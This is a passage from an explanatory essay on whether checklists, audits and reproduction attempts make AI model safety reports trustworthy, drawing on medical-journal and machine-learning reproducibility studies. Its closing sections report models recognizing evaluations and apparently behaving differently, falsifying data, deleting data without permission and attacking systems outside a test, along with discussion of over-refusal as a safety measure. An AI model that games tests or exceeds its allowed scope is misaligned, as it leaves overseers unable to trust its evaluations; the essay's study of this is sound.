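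The success rate under the compulsory checklist was only 16.4%, partly because a paper had to satisfy every relevant item. If papers met each of four items 94% of the time, independently, only about 78% would meet all four. Papers did much better on single items. After the change, 68% addressed random assignment, 63% addressed whether the people involved knew which group each animal was in, and 64% addressed sample size. Only 31% reported whether any animals had been excluded.

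Most of these papers satisfied an item by admitting that the researchers had not taken the precaution. Of the 117 papers that met the item on sample size, 90 stated that no calculation had been done. The share of papers with a calculation rose only from 2% to 15%. The checklist was right to accept these admissions, because a reader who knows that nobody calculated the sample size can treat the result with more caution. But the checklist changed what researchers reported much more than how they had worked. They completed it during revision, when most of the experiments were already over.

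An AI developer that first looks at a checklist while writing its model report can earn full credit under STREAM by disclosing that nobody checked the automated marking. To improve the evidence, it would have to go back and check the marking.

### What happens when somebody checks

The difference between PLOS ONE and the Nature journals suggests that enforcement matters, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Four other research teams have run randomized trials of specific changes intended to work better than a simple request.

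Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, gave authors a checklist that combined the CONSORT extensions relevant to their trial's design and treatment. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tried to reach authors earlier, with writing templates that contained the checklist items. They found no reliable evidence that the templates helped.

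In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) emailed peer reviewers ten important items that authors often report badly, and asked them to request anything missing. They ran two trials of this approach, one on reports of finished clinical trials and the other on published plans for new ones.

*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes the most intensive intervention. At BMJ Open, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked each manuscript against eight of its core items and wrote the authors a request about every gap, which the editor sent with the ordinary reviews. For example, the researcher might ask them to say who did not know which treatment patients received, instead of just calling the trial "double-blind".

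| Trial | What the journal or researchers added | Papers compared | Average completeness with the addition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | A request for a checklist, which nobody checked | 672 | 39.5% of items (median) | 36.8% (median) |
| Hopewell and colleagues | A tailored checklist for authors | 197 | 51% | 47% |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | A reminder to reviewers of ten items | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% |
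| Speich and colleagues, trial plans | A reminder to reviewers of ten items | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Blanco and colleagues | An expert who checked eight items and requested corrections | 24 | 7.0 of 8 items | 5.7 of 8 items |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable because each team scored different items. Within each row, only the expert's check produced a clear overall improvement. Blanco and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.43 items out of eight (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58), after adjusting for the manuscripts' initial quality. The interval is wide because the trial had only 24 manuscripts, one journal and one checker. The journal also rejected six manuscripts before revision, so the team had to estimate their final scores.

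The other rows help to explain why this one worked. A short list is easier to use, and both the expert and the Nature study concentrated on a few core items. But the reviewers' list, also short at ten items, made no measurable difference. Reviewers could ignore the email, and many probably had other priorities, whereas BMJ Open authors received a specific request about their own manuscript in an editor's decision letter. A short list seems to help mainly because it lets somebody check each item properly.

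Even a short check took the expert an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, or about 11 minutes per item. At that pace, checking one AI test against all 28 of STREAM's criteria would take about five hours, and a model report may describe dozens of tests. The Nature study needed 35 assessors to score fewer than 900 papers. Although the assessors were trained, they agreed on one question about the statistics no more often than chance would predict, and an editor would struggle to enforce an item like that.

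Authors can also misunderstand what a checklist is for. More than a third of the manuscripts registered for the tailored CONSORT checklist dropped out of the analysis, mostly because they did not report randomized trials. For almost a quarter of the remaining manuscripts, authors chose the wrong extension or missed one they needed. AI developers could make similar mistakes with a standard that has different criteria for human and automated marking, although a company with a safety team may have more help than a typical medical researcher.

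### What AI companies disclose

The nearest equivalent for AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and business practices. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The rise in 2024 is the most useful evidence that asking developers for information can lead them to disclose it. The index invited companies to submit information they had not previously made public, and each developer's new disclosures covered an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Different companies took part in the two years, so the averages do not track a fixed group. But the new disclosures did add to the public record, and companies made them without a legal duty. Unlike PLOS ONE authors, the companies knew that somebody would read their answers and publish a score.

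The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators, so a company that disclosed the same facts in both years could have received a lower score. Companies may also have become more secretive, but the averages alone don't show how much each change contributed. Keeping the same items on a checklist makes scores comparable over time, but it also lets companies learn which disclosures raise their scores, and the items may become outdated as the technology changes.

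An average also doesn't show which facts are missing. A company could raise its index score by publishing a clearer policy for users and still omit the full account of elicitation that Reed and colleagues found missing from all three model reports.

### Checklists compared with papers

Some medical journals publish the checklists that authors submit, so outsiders can compare the answers with the papers. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually*, did this for 12 randomly chosen clinical trials. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, but none had used it. The team checked six core items in the other six papers, and only one paper fully matched its checklist.

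The sample was tiny and the grading was strict. If an author gave the wrong location for a fact that did appear in the paper, the team counted the answer as only partly consistent. Many of the errors also look like honest misunderstandings. In one case, the authors claimed, probably sincerely, to have explained how they concealed the order of treatments. The paper said that somebody had picked a card blindly for each participant, which does not tell readers whether staff could have learned the order in advance or picked again.

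The later trial at BMJ Open supports the same conclusion. All 24 manuscripts came with a completed checklist, but before the intervention they adequately reported an average of only about 4.6 of the eight core items. Some checklists may have disclosed the gaps, but an editor who checked only that the form was complete would not have known about them. Blanco and colleagues suspect that completed checklists falsely reassure editors and reviewers in this way. They did not test this, but it matches the critics' worry that readers treat paperwork as evidence of quality.

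Machine learning researchers have tried checklists on a much larger scale. In 2019 NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, required everyone who submitted a paper to answer questions about its method, data and statistics with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports that researchers said they had clearly described their method in 97% of submissions and clearly defined the statistics they reported in about 87%. Yet for 36% of submissions they said that error bars did not apply, which surprised the organizers.

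The conference could check fairly easily whether researchers had provided their code. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) reports that researchers said they had done so for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7% of submissions. More than a quarter of the "yes" answers therefore had no reviewer confirmation.

This does not mean that a quarter of these authors lied. A reviewer could have overlooked a file, and some authors may have meant that they would release the code later. Magnusson and colleagues found comments saying this in responses to a similar checklist. But the question was about as simple as a checklist item can be, and most of the other answers were harder to verify. Pineau and colleagues say they could not settle how accurate authors' answers were. Even when the code is available, it may not reproduce the paper's results.

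Fewer than half of the conference's accepted papers linked to code in 2018, but 74.4% did in the final versions of the 2019 papers. The organizers had introduced the checklist together with a policy of expecting but not requiring code, and a programme in which volunteers tried to repeat published results. They cannot say how much the checklist contributed to the increase.

### When every answer is yes

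Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021 on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Each checklist asked authors up to 19 questions about details such as their model's number of parameters and how they had split the data for training and testing. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend predicted.

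The most likely explanation is that some authors ticked every box to get through a compulsory form. Magnusson and colleagues point out that giving the same answer throughout was the closest an author could come to leaving the form blank, but they did not check the answers against the papers, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a perfect self-assessment deserves more scrutiny than a good one with a few admitted gaps. Reviewers also seem to have judged the papers on their contents rather than the number of ticks, which is reassuring.

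Inaccurate answers make it hard to tell whether a checklist has improved anything. For eight of ten items, authors at these conferences claimed to report the item more often than researchers had found in a manual check of 50 papers from 2018. But this compares authors' own claims with independent checks. Of the submissions, 45.9% claimed to link to code. Discounting that figure by the share of such claims that NeurIPS reviewers did not confirm would lower it to about 33%. The same adjustment could remove some of the apparent improvement in other items.

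A written explanation beside each answer should be more informative than a tick, but authors can improve the explanation without improving the paper. In a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, an AI assistant assessed authors' checklist answers and justifications, and rewriting the justifications raised the ratings it gave even when the papers stayed the same. This weakness could become important if AI developers use models to draft their checklists and regulators use models to grade them, because a grader that sees mainly the answers will reward persuasive writing. Such writing is less likely to sway a grader that has to find each fact in the report, as the expert at BMJ Open did.

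Magnusson and colleagues recommend publishing the completed checklists, so that authors know readers may hold them to their answers. They also want conferences to give authors an extra week to fill in the checklists, because people rushing to meet a deadline make mistakes. Both ideas would suit model reports, but neither would expose a false statement made in both the checklist and the report.

### Clinical trials compared with their registers

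To find that kind of error, a reader needs a record that the authors cannot quietly revise to match their results. Clinical trials have such a record in public registers, which date each entry. Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to register its outcomes (what it will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure after a year). This is meant to stop them from measuring many things and reporting only the ones that turned out well.

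Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, used these records to check five leading medical journals, all of which CONSORT listed as endorsing its checklist. For each of the 67 clinical trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the outcomes in the published paper with those in a plan dated before the trial began, or in a register entry if no plan was public. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes if they say so and explain why, so the team counted any declared change as correct reporting.

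Undeclared discrepancies still appeared in 58 of the 67 trials. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the ones a trial mainly exists to measure, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial on average. A reader with only the paper would not have noticed the discrepancies, because each outcome in it had a proper definition and a result.

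The count of 58 measures how often papers broke the rule. The team deliberately did not judge whether a discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion, so the count does not show how often papers misled doctors about a treatment. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the five journals, reviewed some of the disputed papers and said they found nothing that would justify a correction or a warning to readers. They also complained that register entries were often vague or out of date.

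The editors' objection is partly justified. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public plan from before the start, so the team had to rely on the register for the rest. For one trial, two registers and a plan from the same period listed three different sets of outcomes. A register can settle a dispute only if it has a single, specific entry. But vague entries are a reason to improve the register, and the objection does not explain why authors failed to declare so many clear changes.

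Suppose Model M's developer had created a similar record by publicly registering a test of 260 questions before running it. Anyone without access to the developer's logs could then have seen that the report covered only 200. If the developer had also registered the score that would trigger extra safeguards, it could not have chosen the experts' 55% as its threshold after seeing the result. It could still have dropped faulty questions or changed the threshold for a good reason, as long as it explained the change.

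Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in clinical research, however. A clinical trial takes months and involves hospitals and patients, so its starting date is difficult to hide, but a developer can run 260 questions in an afternoon, look at the score, and register the test the next morning. To rule this out, an outsider would need evidence of when the developer first ran the test, such as complete logs or a public list of signed runs. An outside auditor could also prevent it by writing the questions and keeping them secret until the test.

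### What the journals did with the errors

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals* received only seven letters between them and published them all online immediately, but *Annals* restricted the discussion that followed.

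The editors' replies show that even when evidence is public, there can be no one who takes responsibility for checking it. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registration was more a matter for the people who ran the registers. The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan and the register. This was true, but each comparison took the team one to seven hours, and few doctors would spend that long on one paper. Most of the letters never appeared beside the papers they corrected, so another team would have had to repeat the work.

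The *New England Journal* also told the team that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals. Readers who relied on that list would have expected the journal's editors to check for the errors the team reported.

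## Whether outsiders can reproduce a fully reported result

Suppose Model M's developer has filled in every checklist item and an auditor has confirmed the answers against the logs. An outside team that wants to reproduce the 40% score still needs access to the right parts of the test, and it must decide how close its own score has to be to count as the same result. Most of the evidence on such attempts concerns published machine learning papers, which often come with code and data that model reports lack.

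### Three ways to repeat a test

An outside team could re-run the developer's own test software on the same questions and the same copy of the model. This would expose a mistyped figure or a lucky run, but it would repeat any scoring error in the software. Some re-runs check even less. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) warn in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that a script may rebuild a table from saved numbers instead of running the experiment.

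An outside team could put the same questions to the same model using its own software instead of the developer's. An error in the developer's marking would cause a gap between the two scores.

An outside team could instead reimplement the test from the written description, using similar new questions and its own versions of the prompts and tools. Success would show that the report describes the test well and that the result does not depend on the original 200 questions. Failure would be harder to interpret, because either the report or the team's reading of it could be at fault.

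| The developer withholds | Re-running its software | Repeating with other software | Reimplementing from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model | Impossible | Impossible | Possible only on a different model |
| The questions | Impossible | Impossible | Possible with new questions, which may be easier or harder |
| The prompts and tools | Impossible | Possible with substitutes, which may draw out more or less ability | Possible if the report describes them in detail |

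McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers may withhold all three in tests for dangerous abilities. Selling access to the model only partly solves the problem. Customers can query the released Model M, but if the developer ran the test with safeguards off, they cannot query the version it tested. A team that reimplements the test on another model may learn whether the questions are good, but learns nothing about Model M's score.

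### How often researchers succeed

In a study published in 2019, Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code, even when it was public. He avoided the code because, as The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* explains, if nobody can get the result without it, the paper may have left out something important, and the code may contain bugs that inflate the result. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) met that standard.

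*Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. Some of the increase may reflect which authors were willing to help, since those with solid results have less to fear from questions. But the increase also suggests that papers leave out details their authors could easily supply. Clear writing, including informative pseudocode, predicted success better than anything else.

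Published code lets outsiders re-run a result, and authors may be releasing less of it. Hicsonmez and colleagues used a language model to look for code in more than 55,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They report a marked decline in 2025 at all five, but their tables show a milder change. At the four conferences that meet every year, the share of papers with code for training the model fell from about 45% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. The share with any code, for training or testing, fell only from 49% to 48%. Some authors may also have released their code too late to be counted. The team was consulting citation records in January 2026, weeks after the last of the 2025 conferences, and code sometimes appears months after a paper.

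The share of papers with code is even less certain than the trend. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, examined 100 randomly chosen papers from one of the same conferences and found code for 87. They sampled only papers with experiments, which explains part of the gap. More worryingly, their AI system found code that produced every result it traced for only eight of the papers. The system could have missed some files, but when 11 researchers judged 120 of the discrepancies it reported, they called only 1.7% incorrect.

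### 2,226 papers in 19 days

In summer 2026, Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited volunteers to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine learning conference, using coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* told the agents to attempt every paper they took on, even if its authors had released no code, and to record the exact commands, output and duration of each run in a logbook. In 19 days, 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks.

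Despite its title, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports full reproductions of only 266 (12%) of the 2,226 papers that volunteers examined. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Many other attempts were inconclusive because something was missing or the volunteers could afford only a small version of the experiment.

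Some of the confirmed errors would have remained even with a perfect checklist. In one paper, padding tokens (filler that makes texts the same length) had distorted the evaluation, and its authors could have described their method fully and honestly without noticing.

People who try to reproduce results also make mistakes. The organizers withdrew one claimed refutation of a paper after finding that the volunteers had compared running times in different units. The scoring may have encouraged bold claims, because Hugging Face gave two points for a full reproduction or a full refutation, one for a small-scale reproduction and none for an inconclusive attempt. However, the organizers rechecked every claimed refutation.

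The success rates are a poor guide to whether outsiders can reproduce model reports, because volunteers could sometimes use a different model and still earn credit for a full reproduction. They could replace a company's private model with a similar open one if the paper used it only as a tool. This makes sense for a paper about a new method, which should work with more than one model. But a capability claim is about one particular model, so reproducing it requires that model.

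### AI agents as reproducers

Agents could make reproduction cheap enough to become routine, but their results so far are mixed. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same 100 papers and whatever the papers' authors had released. For each paper, the RECLAIM team chose in advance the cheapest experiment that supported the main claim, the figure the agents had to reach and the margin allowed. One task was to obtain 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images.

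Success depended on what the authors had shared. With code, data and trained weights, the best agent reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%). Without the weights, the best agent had to train the model first and reproduced 9 of 33 (27%). Without code, the best agent reproduced 5 of 33 (15%). Across all agents and papers, 73 of 400 runs succeeded.

These figures reflect the agents' ability more than the papers' reproducibility. The team had checked that the materials for the easiest group of papers were available, yet every agent failed on most of them. Failed runs used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so most agents stopped too early. In 63 runs, the agent wrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The team also did not test the strongest models now available, and agents may improve quickly with training on replication. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate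 Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes a fairly small model, with 27 billion weights, that beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on new replication tasks after training on similar ones.

An agent's own report of success also needs checking. Salunkhe and colleagues had a separate model trace each reported number to the run that produced it, and that model gave a zero to any agent that had copied the number from the paper.

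Reading code costs much less than running it. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 problems that users had reported with the public code of 1,149 papers, then asked agents to predict them from the paper and code alone. On papers from a 2026 conference, the best agent cost an average of $1.26 per run. For about 90% of the papers, at least one of its first ten findings resembled a reported problem, but it exactly identified only 25% of the individual problems. Every paper in the study had at least one reported problem, so the 90% figure does not show how the agent would treat sound code. More than half of the problems involved code that ran without crashing but with the wrong setup.

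The obvious way for an AI developer to use an agent is to have it read the test software before publication. Agents can also save outsiders a great deal of labour, but only after the developer has provided something to run.

### The same weights with different software

Even a team with the right weights and questions may get a different score if it uses a different inference engine, the software that loads the weights and produces the answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five inference engines and a standard reference program, using the same prompts, settings and hardware.

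The largest difference was 16.6 percentage points. A model with 7 billion weights scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the reference program, but 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. For three of the other models, the engines' scores on this test differed by at most half a point. On a harder science test with 198 questions, the gap between the best and worst engine ranged from 3.5 to 8.6 points across all the models.

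Much of the 16.6-point gap came from Ollama's default settings, which a team can correct if it knows about them. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of each prompt and penalized the model for repeating words, which is unhelpful when the model must carry numbers from one line of working to the next. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and in a separate test, removing the penalty raised it by 11.7.

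Full reporting cannot easily remove differences caused by the inference engine, the software that runs the model. To save time, engines do the arithmetic in different orders, with slightly different rounding. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, which then affects the words that follow. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that swapping a single component inside one engine changed the text for 39% to 55% of prompts, although a reworded answer is often still right.

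Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, found that the effect of changing inference software depends on the model. Across several tests, switching from the reference program to Ollama changed one small model's scores by an average of 5.5 points and another's by only 1. A developer therefore has to measure the effect on its own model rather than apply a standard correction.

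The choice of engine can also affect safety results. In Pape and colleagues' experiments, one model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards varied by 8.9 points between engines. A developer could test a model on research software, serve it to customers on a faster engine and still truthfully report that the weights were identical. The experiments covered models with up to 30 billion weights, so the size of the effect in the largest models is unknown.

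Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 papers whose authors ran language models themselves but released no code. Only 36% named the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the engine, its version and its settings. Someone who tests a model through a company's service can't see these details, and should instead record the provider, the date and every setting the service exposes.

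### How close two scores should be

Chance alone will separate two honest scores. If Model M answers 40% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary between samples of similar questions, is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

If a team writes 200 new questions, its score has the same uncertainty as the original. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points, so 95% of differences due to chance should fall within 9.6 points (1.96 × 4.9) in either direction. A score of 48% would therefore be unsurprising, even though it lies outside the 33% to 47% interval around the original result, because that interval accounts for the uncertainty in only one of the scores.

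When a test is small, a similar score on a rerun is almost no evidence that the original result was reproduced. If the original and the rerun each use a sample of 30 questions, their scores could differ by about 25 points by chance, so any rerun score from 15% to 65% would be consistent with an original score of 40%. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would require about 740 questions in each sample.

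If the team uses the same 200 questions, the 9.6-point margin is too wide, because the choice of questions no longer adds random variation. The team needs a paired comparison, which looks only at the questions whose marks changed.

Suppose the repeat scores 46%, with 92 correct answers instead of 80. If 14 answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, something other than chance has probably changed, such as the engine or the marking. A split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time if changes were equally likely in both directions. If instead 36 answers improved and 24 got worse, the total would still be 92, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Masoudian and colleagues used this calculation, called McNemar's test, to compare engines.

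A reader who has only the totals, 80 and 92, cannot tell these cases apart. Pape and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the result for every question. Model M's developer could do this without revealing dangerous or secret questions by listing only question numbers, each marked "right" or "wrong". The list would also show changes that cancel out in the total. If 30 answers improved and 30 got worse, the score would still be 40%, but the model would be behaving quite differently.

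A report should state two tolerances, one for repeating the test on the same questions and one for repeating it on fresh ones. For the same questions, the developer could run the test several times and write, for example, "Five runs on this engine gave between 77 and 83 correct answers." For fresh questions, it could give the 9.6 points and the calculation behind them. The developer should choose both tolerances before anyone attempts a repeat, as Salunkhe and colleagues did, because otherwise it could call almost any result consistent. The organizers of STAI-X 2026, a machine learning conference, asked authors to state a tolerance for any result they did not expect to be matched exactly.

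Neither tolerance covers a change in the engine or the model that grades the answers. More questions and runs reduce the effect of chance, but an engine that lowers every score by 5 points will still do so after a thousand runs. A tolerance is therefore useful only if the report also names the software it applies to.

### Checking logs and recounting scores

Outsiders who cannot run a model may still be able to check its output. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose two checks for conference papers. In the first, authors would submit the logs of their main experiments, and a reviewer would compare logged details, such as the amount of data used and the final scores, with the paper. In the second, authors would submit the model's answers and the code that scores them, and a reviewer would run the code to see whether it gives the published score.

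The checking takes little time. In a small trial, five experienced reviewers took about five minutes on average to check a short scoring script, and between 45 minutes and an hour to check a longer one. Companies that refuse to release a model may agree to release its answers to a public test, since this avoids some of the usual objections to sharing. Answers to questions about weapons would have to go to a trusted body instead of being released publicly.

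For Model M, a reviewer could re-mark the 200 answers and confirm that 80 are right. This would catch an arithmetic error or a faulty marking script, but not the 60 dropped questions, because the developer would submit only the 200 answers. The log of the original run would show the dropped questions, but the developer chooses which log to send and could rerun the test with only the 200 questions to produce a log without them.

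The authors acknowledge that result files "may be forged", and that logs cannot rule out that a model looked up the answers. Their checks are better at catching mistakes than fraud. Still, they argue that inventing a file of answers takes more work than misreporting a number, and is much harder to excuse as carelessness if caught.

Outsiders who can query the model can make forgery riskier by choosing some entries at random and asking those questions again. The developer would have to publish the file before they choose, so that it could not prepare for those questions. For models that outsiders cannot reach, Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that an independent body could run the authors' code on a secure server and report the result. They doubt this will happen soon, because such a server would be expensive to build and maintain.

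## Whether an accurate test report supports the safety claim

If outsiders repeat Model M's test and get 40% again, they have confirmed its score, but they still don't know whether it is safe to release. Volkswagen's diesel cars show how much test results can differ from performance in use. In official laboratory tests, the cars met US limits on nitrogen oxide emissions. The figures were true, other laboratories could reproduce them, and the tested cars were the same as the ones on sale. But in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The following year, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in nearly half a million cars recognized the official test and ran the full emission controls only then.

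An AI test can mislead in the same way if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Even without any cheating, a test can mislead if the testers drew out too little of the model's ability, if the test measured something other than the harm, or if people use the model in conditions unlike the test conditions.

### Weak elicitation

A test is much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that solves a problem has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with better prompts or more time. OpenAI acknowledges this in its card for GPT-6 Astra by calling its capability results a lower bound. But safety claims often depend on the failures, since the usual argument is that a model scored too low to be dangerous.

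Refusals can leave a large gap between an accurate test report and the safety claim it is meant to support. GPT-6 Astra refused or only partly answered many of OpenAI's biology questions because OpenAI had trained it to be careful. OpenAI therefore published two scores for these tests, one as marked and one that counts every refusal as correct, and compared both with a threshold taken from experts' performance.

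| Test | Threshold | Score as marked | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The treatment of refusals changes the outcome only in the last row. The model answered 38 of those 60 questions correctly, and the adjustment also counts the 16 it refused as correct. To reach the threshold of 48, it would have had to know the answers to 10 of those 16. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, and at that rate it would have known about 14. But it may have refused the harder questions, so neither score shows its real ability. A report that gave only the unadjusted score of 63% would be accurate, but readers would conclude that the model fell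 well short of the experts.

As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. However, the adjusted score rises whenever a developer trains a model to refuse more, even if the model has learned no new biology. OpenAI thinks this explains most of the large jumps in some of its results. Testing a version without the refusal training would give a single figure instead of a range.

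Limits on computing cause a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to break into a simulated network. The model succeeded on one network and got stuck in another, but its performance was still improving when it reached the limit. A checklist could record that limit correctly, but readers still wouldn't know how well the model would do with 200 million tokens. With scores at several limits, they could see whether the improvement was levelling off.

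### A test of something other than the harm

Most tests of whether AI models pose a biological danger are written exams, but the worry is about what people could do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

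The models had done very well on written tests. One of them, o3, had scored 44% on the harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which, according to OpenAI, 36 expert virologists averaged 22%. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI would complete the three core laboratory tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them.

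Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts wrote the exam questions in technical language. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences when participants needed to join pieces of DNA. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Poor elicitation by users may also have contributed, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

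Reed and colleagues graded three model reports, which covered models used in this trial. Even if those reports had met every STREAM criterion, readers could not have learned from them how much the models would help a beginner with lab work.

The trial also does not prove that the models were harmless. So few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from a 76% fall in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold rise. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. There were also signs of a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. This kind of help consists largely of getting beginners started, which a written exam on troubleshooting could miss, so an exam can understate a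 danger as well as overstate it.

The trial also shows how long a more valid test can take. The last session took place in August 2025, and the results came out the following February, after newer models had replaced most of those in the study. A developer deciding on a release cannot wait that long or safely assume that a result for o3 applies to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic has raised the same problem for tests of how models talk to people. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, by Kumari, summarizes recommendations published on November 13, 2026, in which the company criticizes refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score, but someone in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic advises developers to begin with a precise question about the behaviour they want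 to test, and to ask specialists such as psychologists or biologists what a good answer looks like. It also advises them to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and to check any AI model that grades the answers, because it may pass an answer that contains a warning and overlook the dangerous information beside it.

Anthropic also separates tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change altered its behaviour. A safety claim often needs the second kind. Showing that a model did not help users, rather than only that they did not complete the task, requires comparing them with people who had no model, which is why Hong and colleagues needed their second group.

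### Models that recognize a test

thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The rates for GPT-6 Astra were already substantial. OpenAI gave the model 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had previously set for AI agents, with another model imitating the responses of the computer system. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, using scenarios designed to tempt the model into deception or sabotage, found it in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% when the model reasoned for longest.

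OpenAI used the coding tasks to argue that GPT-6 Astra behaves better than its predecessor. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for the new model and 73 times for the old one. To see whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, the new model still had about 57% fewer such flags.

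This check makes the simplest form of the objection unlikely, but it removes only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra often recognizes tests silently. OpenAI's second check does not depend on the model's reasoning. OpenAI showed another AI model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation was quite realistic, at least to that judge.

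Apollo drew a more pessimistic conclusion from its own tests. In one test, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given the model's awareness and the three days available for testing. The two positions are compatible if realistic coding tasks provide stronger evidence than invented scenarios, as they probably do.

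A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet appeared to be reachable by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. It often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. AISI notes that if the model attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, those 60 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. But the outside systems in Anthropic's misconfigured tests were real, so it isn't safe to assume that models judge this reliably.

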